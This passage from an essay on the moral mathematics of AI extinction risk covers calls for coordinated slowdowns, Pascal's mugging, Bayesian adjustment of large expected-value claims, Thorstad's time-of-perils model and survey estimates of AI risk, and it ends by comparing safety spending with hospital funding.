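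Many people inside the industry want such an agreement. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI research. They said that companies and countries face intense pressure not to slow down alone. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that some earlier slowdowns were a good first step, but he wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of decisions by single companies. Anthropic has said that a pause would need the leading developers to take part and to show that they had slowed, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*.

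A government can go further than a company because it can make every developer in its territory slow down at once. Those developers can then no longer argue that a domestic competitor would take their place, though the government may still argue that a foreign one would. Lifland thinks reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try to negotiate a joint slowdown. Amodei considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable, but he also supports coordination with China.

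Citizens can contribute to such an agreement by voting, writing to legislators or giving to a campaign. One person's effort almost certainly will not decide whether governments reach it. But if they do and it holds, developers can no longer say that someone else would have built the dangerous system anyway.

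## Should a claim be believed less because the stakes it names are enormous?

People asked to help prevent extinction usually have to take someone else's word for how much is at stake. The larger the claim, the more reason they may have to doubt it. If a claim's credibility falls as fast as its stakes rise, someone who offers $80 whatever number they read is not making a mistake.

Bostrom (2009) explores this in *Pascal's mugging*, a short dialogue. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to bring back more money the next day. Pascal gives him a one in 1,000 chance of keeping his word, so the mugger offers 2,000 times what the wallet contains. Pascal refuses, because he thinks the mugger much less likely to repay 20,000 livres than 100.

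The mugger then says that he has magical powers, and asks how likely it is that he has them and would use them to keep any promise he might make. Pascal says one in 10 quadrillion, or 10⁻¹⁶. The mugger promises him 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life for the wallet, which is worth one happy day to him. The expected return is

10⁻¹⁶ × 10¹⁸ = 100 happy days

Pascal sees no flaw in the mathematics and hands over the wallet.

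A ceiling on value would have saved Pascal, but it has the problems that Beckstead and Thomas describe. He could instead have kept lowering the probability as the promise grew, as he did when the mugger offered livres. His mistake was to name a single probability for any promise before he heard how large it was. If the mugger is at least ten times less likely to keep a promise that is ten times larger, raising the promise never makes it worth the wallet.

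### A penalty for leverage

Why should the probability fall that fast? Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, named the problem in *Pascal's Mugging* (2007) and said he had no satisfactory answer. In *Pascal's Muggle* (2013), he argues that a preference for simple explanations doesn't solve it, because a short description can define a gigantic number. A googol is 1 followed by 100 zeros, and a googolplex is 1 followed by a googol zeros. A story about saving a googolplex people is hardly more complicated than one about saving a thousand.

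The economist Robin Hanson suggested a penalty based on how rare it is to have power over many people. Suppose that N people exist and that at most ten of them can decide the fate of everyone. A person who doesn't yet know which of the N they are has at most a 10/N chance of being one of the ten. The number of people whose fate they should expect to decide is then at most

N × 10/N = 10

The size of the claim cancels out of the offer's expected value. This is the purest defence of a flat response, since it gives a scope elasticity of exactly 0. If the mugger does something that an honest wizard would be a million times more likely to do than a liar, his offer becomes about a million times more valuable, but adding another zero to the number of lives still doesn't raise its value.

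Yudkowsky calls this a leverage penalty and imagines a passer-by who applies it strictly. The mugger tears open the sky to prove his powers, and the passer-by still refuses to pay, because nobody could ever see enough evidence to overcome odds of a googolplex to one. The passer-by, who is a physicist, later rejects a colleague's equations although they fit all the data. He does so because, if they were true, humanity could have a googolplex descendants, and people alive today would have so much influence that the penalty would rule the equations out.

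With smaller numbers the penalty is less absurd. Yudkowsky supposes that the reachable universe could support 10⁸⁰ centuries of life, and that its fate depends on the 100 billion humans who have lived so far. Allowing for up to ten decisions of similar importance, the prior probability of being one of those humans is 10 × 10¹¹ ÷ 10⁸⁰, or 10⁻⁶⁸. Each bit of evidence doubles the odds, so about 226 bits would overcome this penalty, and a person's eyes take in about a million bits a second. If eight billion lives are at stake, the penalty is ten in eight billion. Overcoming that takes only about 30 bits, which the head of a leading AI company gets by going to work.

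The penalty does little to justify the Atlanta shoppers' insensitivity to numbers. It applies to claims that one person has extraordinary power, and nobody told a shopper that the fate of 200,000 birds depended on them alone. The claim that nets over ponds might save 2 per cent of a large flock isn't extraordinary either.

### Shrinking a large estimate

Charity evaluators face a more ordinary version of the problem. In GiveWell's *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the evaluator, objects to donors who multiply rough guesses together and give to whichever charity comes out highest. By that method, someone who could save a drowning child by ruining a $1,000 suit should let the child drown if they guess wildly that spending $1,000 on medical research would save two lives.

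Karnofsky compares charities with restaurants. Most people would trust an average of 4.75 stars from 200 reviews more than an average of 5 from three reviews. A beer-rating website accounts for this by adding ten imaginary reviews at the site's average score of 3.66. By that rule, the restaurant with three perfect reviews would score 3.97 and the one with 200 reviews would score 4.70.

The same idea works for estimates of how much good an action does. A prior is what one expects of an action before seeing the estimate. Suppose that the prior is a bell curve centred on 0 with standard deviation s, and that the estimate X has an error with standard deviation e. Dario Amodei, who now heads Anthropic, worked out the mathematics for Karnofsky's post:

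adjusted value = X × s² ÷ (s² + e²)

If s is 10 and the error is as large as the estimate X, so that the true value could easily be 0 or 2X, then the adjusted value is 100X ÷ (100 + X²). The table compares this with two cases where the estimates are more reliable.

| Estimate | Error as large as the estimate | Error a tenth of the estimate | Error always 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 9.9 | 5 |
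| 100 | 1 | 50 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 9.9 | 500 |

In the first column of results, a bigger claim is worth less, so a donor should prefer a charity that says it does 10 units of good to one that says it does 1,000. Karnofsky uses this against the mugger, whose offer loses value in Karnofsky's model with every zero he adds to his figure. Simply assuming a 99.99 per cent chance that the figure is worthless may seem cautious, but the offer would still gain value with every zero.

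The result depends on the error growing with the claim. If the error stays at 10, as in the last column, a claim a hundred times larger is worth a hundred times more. The result also depends on a prior with thin tails, which makes extreme values almost impossible. A true value of 100 is ten standard deviations from the centre, where the curve is about 10²² times lower than at its peak. *Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity* objects that such a prior rules out enormous benefits before anyone looks at the evidence, and that nothing people have experienced justifies this much confidence. The philosopher Toby Ord made a similar objection in the comments on Karnofsky's post.

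An example from *Bayesian Adjustment* shows how much the prior probability of an extreme value matters. An invention called a metawidget is worth 0 with probability 0.4999, 1 with probability 0.5 and 100 with probability 0.0001. An analysis of metawidgets gives the right answer half the time and otherwise picks one of the three values at random. It is therefore four times as likely to give 100 when the true value is 100 as when it isn't. Yet an answer of 100 raises the expected value only from 0.51 to 0.54. If the prior probability of 100 had been 0.01, the same answer would have raised the expected value to about 4.4.

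Suppose instead that the true values and the errors both range over several powers of ten, so that the bell curves describe the logarithm of the value. A larger claim is then always worth more, though less than in proportion. The scope elasticity is s² ÷ (s² + e²), where s and e are the spreads of the true values and the errors, measured in powers of ten. If the two spreads are equal, the elasticity is 0.5, and a claim a thousand times larger is worth about 32 times as much.

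This is a respectable defence of moderate insensitivity. An elasticity of 0.2, close to what the British road-safety survey found, would be reasonable for someone who thought the error had twice the spread of the prior. Doubt also predicts that people will respond more when they see two quantities together, since a source that exaggerates one has probably exaggerated the other as much. But the 0.02 of the bird study would require an error with seven times the spread of the prior, so shoppers would have had to treat the researchers' figures as almost pure noise. In the Norwegian oil-spill survey, the elasticity barely rose when the researchers allowed for how likely people thought the spill was. (That question was about the chance of a spill and not about whether people believed its stated size.)

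Choosing a prior is difficult. David Barry, a reader of Karnofsky's post, took an estimate of $100 per life saved and assumed that it belonged to the best 5 per cent of charities. If the middle 95 per cent of charities differ in cost-effectiveness by a factor of 10,000, a typical charity spends about $4,500 per life saved. If they differ by a factor of ten, it spends about $260. Applying a prior may also correct the estimate twice, since the person who made it may already have made it less optimistic because it looked too good to be true.

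### Why the best-looking option disappoints

People who always choose the option with the highest estimate should expect to be disappointed, even if every estimate is unbiased. This is called the optimizer's curse. Suppose that ten programmes would each save 100 lives, and that the errors in the estimates average zero, with a standard deviation of 50. The highest of the ten estimates will be about 177 on average, but the programme chosen will still save only 100 lives. Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019) points out that donors who compare charities informally are exposed to the curse too.

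The curse is worse when the estimates are rougher. With a standard deviation of 200, the highest of the ten averages about 408. So a donor who compares hospitals, whose results are fairly well known, with programmes to prevent extinction will tend to find the highest estimate among the prevention programmes, even if they do no more good than the hospitals. The remedy is to shrink rough estimates more than precise ones, as Karnofsky does.

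A government has a further reason to do this, because if it funded whoever named the highest stakes, every applicant would name higher ones and nobody would gain by showing how they reached their figures.

### How long would the future last?

The largest numbers in the debate come from multiplying a population by a very long time. William MacAskill imagines ten billion people living in each century for another 500 million years, or 5 × 10¹⁶ future lives. Thorstad (2023) objects in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* that surviving one danger doesn't secure all those centuries, because other dangers will follow. The risk of extinction would have to stay below about two in a million per century for humanity to have even a one in 100 million chance of lasting a billion years.

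David Thorstad works through the consequences in *High risk, low reward*, using a simple model that he credits to Ord. Each century has the same value v and the same risk of extinction r. The expected value of the future, including the present century, is

v × (1 − r) ÷ r

At a risk of 20 per cent this is worth four centuries, and at 0.1 per cent it is worth 999. Now suppose that people reduce this century's risk by a fraction f and leave later risks unchanged. Surviving this century secures the century itself and the expected future after it, which together are worth v/r. The chance of survival rises by f × r, so the gain is

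f × r × v/r = f × v

Removing this century's risk completely is therefore worth one century of human existence, whether the risk is 20 per cent or 2 per cent. On MacAskill's figures, a policy that lowers the chance of extinction this century by one in a million saves 50 billion lives in expectation. If every century has a 20 per cent risk, the same policy saves only 50,000.

Future populations may also be much smaller than the planet could support. Thorstad cites a projection by the economists Michael Geruso and Dean Spears that only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born, even without a catastrophe, if women go on having about 1.66 children each. This greatly reduces the number of future lives at stake, but it still leaves more than the eight billion or so needed to support Parfit's view that the last 1 per cent of deaths would be a greater loss than the first 99 per cent.

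Thorstad accepts that preventing extinction could have astronomical value if humanity is passing through a "time of perils", with high risk now and very low risk afterwards. The table shows how many centuries' worth of value people gain by cutting this century's risk by a tenth, assuming the risk is 20 per cent per century while the danger lasts.

| Risk per century afterwards | Danger lasts 2 centuries | Danger lasts 10 centuries | Danger lasts 20 centuries |
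|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 27 | 3 |

He doubts that the danger will pass so quickly or that the safety will be so complete. More powerful technology could make later centuries riskier, and he sees little reason to expect humanity to become wise enough to compensate.

Several readers replied to *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, a version of the argument posted on the Effective Altruism Forum. One pointed out that if civilisation has an even chance of reaching lasting safety, its expected future is nearly as long, on a logarithmic scale, as if safety were certain. Another objected to treating each century's risk as independent, because if humanity survives 79 more centuries, the most likely reason is that the risk was lower than people feared. Similarly, a team that wins far more games than expected was probably better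 than people thought.

For example, suppose it's equally likely that every century has a 20 per cent extinction risk or that every century has a 0.01 per cent risk. The average risk this century is about 10 per cent. A constant 10 per cent risk would give an expected future of nine centuries, but averaging over the two cases gives about 5,000, nearly all of it from the low-risk case.

A long expected future isn't enough to refute Thorstad's argument, however. Halving this century's risk is worth half a century in both the dangerous case and the safe one, so it is worth half a century overall. One commenter warned against taking credit both for reducing risk in a world that stays dangerous and for saving the future of a world that was always safe. Reducing the risk has enormous value only if the danger is high now and falls later, but that possibility need not be very likely. If there is a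 one in ten chance that the risk is 20 per cent this century and 0.01 per cent in every later one, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth about 20 centuries.

AI is the most obvious reason to expect such a fall. One reader suggested that the first superhuman AI will either destroy humanity or protect it from later ones, so the danger would come only once. Thorstad sets AI aside in a footnote as too large a subject for his paper. One can doubt that a single system would gain so much control, or that anyone should want it to, but his conclusion about AI safety requires near certainty that nothing like this will happen.

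Mathers (2025), in *Is There Actually a Standard or Convincing Response to David Thorstad's Criticisms*, asked for replies to Thorstad. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, answered that some people want to create vast numbers of digital minds, so present birth rates are a poor guide to the distant future. A user called trammell based another reply on asteroid monitoring, where scientists can predict the danger precisely. Critics objected that little else in the field is so predictable, least of all AI. Mathers also noted that Thorstad had probably not searched as hard for errors that make the future look too small as for errors that make it look too large.

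None of this applies to people already alive. Halving a 20 per cent risk of extinction saves 800 million of them in expectation, while halving a 2 per cent risk saves 80 million. For them, the first reduction is worth ten times as much as the second, although the two are equally valuable in Thorstad's simple model.

### Doubting a number and ignoring a chance

The arguments so far concern whether to believe a claim. In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019), the philosopher Bradley Monton instead defends ignoring any probability that is small enough, however great the prize and however reliable the odds.

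Karnofsky's adjustment and Monton's rule give different results for a fair lottery. Suppose that a machine draws one ticket from ten billion, and everyone can inspect both the machine and the prize. Because neither the odds nor the prize is in doubt, Karnofsky's adjustment barely changes the expected value of a ticket. Monton's rule could make the ticket worthless, since it treats probabilities below some threshold as zero. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon put the threshold at one in 10,000, reasoning that a healthy man of 56 ignores his chance of dying within a day.

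Hayden Wilkinson's *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022) argues against such rules. Fanaticism is roughly what Beckstead and Thomas call recklessness, a willingness to give up a sure good for a tiny chance of a great enough one. People who reject it can care far too much about tiny differences in probability. For example, if they ignore any probability below one in a million, they would prefer a chance of saving one person that is just above that threshold to a chance of saving everyone on Earth that is just below it.

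Wilkinson also considers facts that nobody can now affect, such as how much people suffered in ancient India. Someone unsure about these facts may find that a long shot stochastically dominates a sure thing once they count all the value in the world, and so should take the long shot. But an opponent of fanaticism might know that they would prefer the sure thing after studying Indian history, whatever they learned. It's very odd to act on a preference while knowing that learning more would reverse it.

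These are serious problems, and a threshold has a more practical one. On Greaves and MacAskill's lower bound, a $10,000 gift lowers the risk of extinction by one in ten billion, and $1 billion lowers it by one in 100,000. With a threshold of one in a million, 100,000 donors who each gave $10,000 should all ignore the chance that their own gift helps, but a government that spent the same $1 billion should not ignore the chance that its spending helps.

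Doubt also has limits as a defence against such claims. In *Planning for Pascal's Mugging*, Russell (2022) continues Bostrom's dialogue by adding a friend who advises Pascal to allow for mistakes in his own calculations. Russell finds that this prevents only some muggings. The mugger in Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* asks for a pint of beer in a pub and claims no magic powers. He relies on the minute chance that an everyday act will affect the whole future of humanity. A good answer is that refusing the pint might affect the future just as much, and nobody has any idea which would be better. Someone asked to donate to AI safety research can give the same answer only if there is no evidence that the research helps.

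Yudkowsky regrets that people now call any appeal with high stakes a Pascal's mugging. High stakes don't make a disaster improbable, so we have to judge its likelihood separately.

### How likely is extinction from AI?

The best-known estimates of the risk date from 2023, when, as Jones reports, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed more than 2,500 researchers who had published in leading AI outlets. The median estimate was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the question, and the mean was above 10 per cent. The researchers may have raised or lowered their estimates in the three years of rapid progress since.

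The questions covered extinction together with "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", which people might survive, so the answers aren't estimates of the chance that everyone dies. The median answer was 5 per cent when the question was about advances in AI in general and 10 per cent when it was about humans failing to control advanced AI. The second figure should be lower, because failing to control AI is only one of the ways AI could cause a catastrophe. San Francisco museum visitors made the same kind of mistake when they offered more to fight myeloma in the young than myeloma in general.

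Survey results also depend on who answers. Only about 15 per cent of the researchers whom Grace and colleagues contacted took part, and those who worry about AI may have been more likely to reply. In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, the median AI specialist gave a 3 per cent chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100. The median superforecaster, someone with an excellent record of predicting events, gave about 0.4 per cent. Specialists know more about the technology, but many of them chose the subject because it worried them. Superforecasters built their records on questions that resolve within a few years, and that experience may not help much in predicting an event that has never happened.

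Older figures are even harder to compare. *High risk, low reward* quotes a median of 19 per cent for extinction by 2100, from people at a 2008 conference on global catastrophes. It also quotes Ord's one in six for any existential catastrophe by 2100 and the astronomer Martin Rees's 50 per cent for the collapse of civilisation. These are three different events, and AI is only one possible cause of each. The American public's median of 5 per cent in the survey by Coleman and colleagues wasn't about AI alone either.

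Such numbers deserve a lot of doubt, but doubt doesn't push them close to zero. Someone who gives nine times as much weight to an estimate of 0.4 per cent as to one of 10 per cent should put the risk at 1.36 per cent, which still means 109 million expected deaths. Even someone who dismissed the higher estimate completely would put it at 0.4 per cent, or 32 million expected deaths.

### Eight billion is a count

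Karnofsky and Thorstad give good reasons to doubt claims like "trillions of future people". Such claims rest on guesses about survival, birth rates and settlement of other planets, and the errors in these guesses multiply. But the number of people alive today comes from censuses and is off by a few per cent at most, so no adjustment for error will shrink it much.

The case for protecting those people can still fail if the risk is too small or the work is ineffective. Suppose a government can give $1 billion to hospitals that save one child for every $5,000, or 200,000 children in total. To save as many living people on average, spending the same money on protection from AI must lower the risk of extinction by 200,000 ÷ 8 billion, or one in 40,000.

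| Risk that AI kills everyone | Share of that risk which $1 billion must remove |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.025% |
| 1% | 0.25% |
| 0.1% | 2.5% |
| 0.001% | Impossible, even if it removed all of it |

This calculation leaves out future people, so its answer shouldn't depend on whether humanity lasts four more centuries or fills the galaxy. But someone who thinks the risk is a hundred times smaller must expect the money to remove a hundred times as large a share of it to reach the same answer. Jones's model has the same weakness, since the cases where he recommends spending nothing mostly combine a low risk with ineffective safety work.

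Doubt about whether the work is effective is the most damaging, because effectiveness has the least evidence behind it. Nobody has observed a billion dollars of spending reduce the risk of extinction, and some safety research might increase it. A private donor can do little about this except favour groups that publish how they expect to help and what would show that they had failed. A government can pay for tests of whether safety methods work on current systems, and compare the results with their inventors' predictions.

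If the money lowered the risk by only one in 100,000, Greaves and MacAskill's lower bound, it would save 80,000 living people in expectation, fewer than the hospitals would save. The policy could then be the better choice only because of the people who might live later, so the number of those people would matter again.
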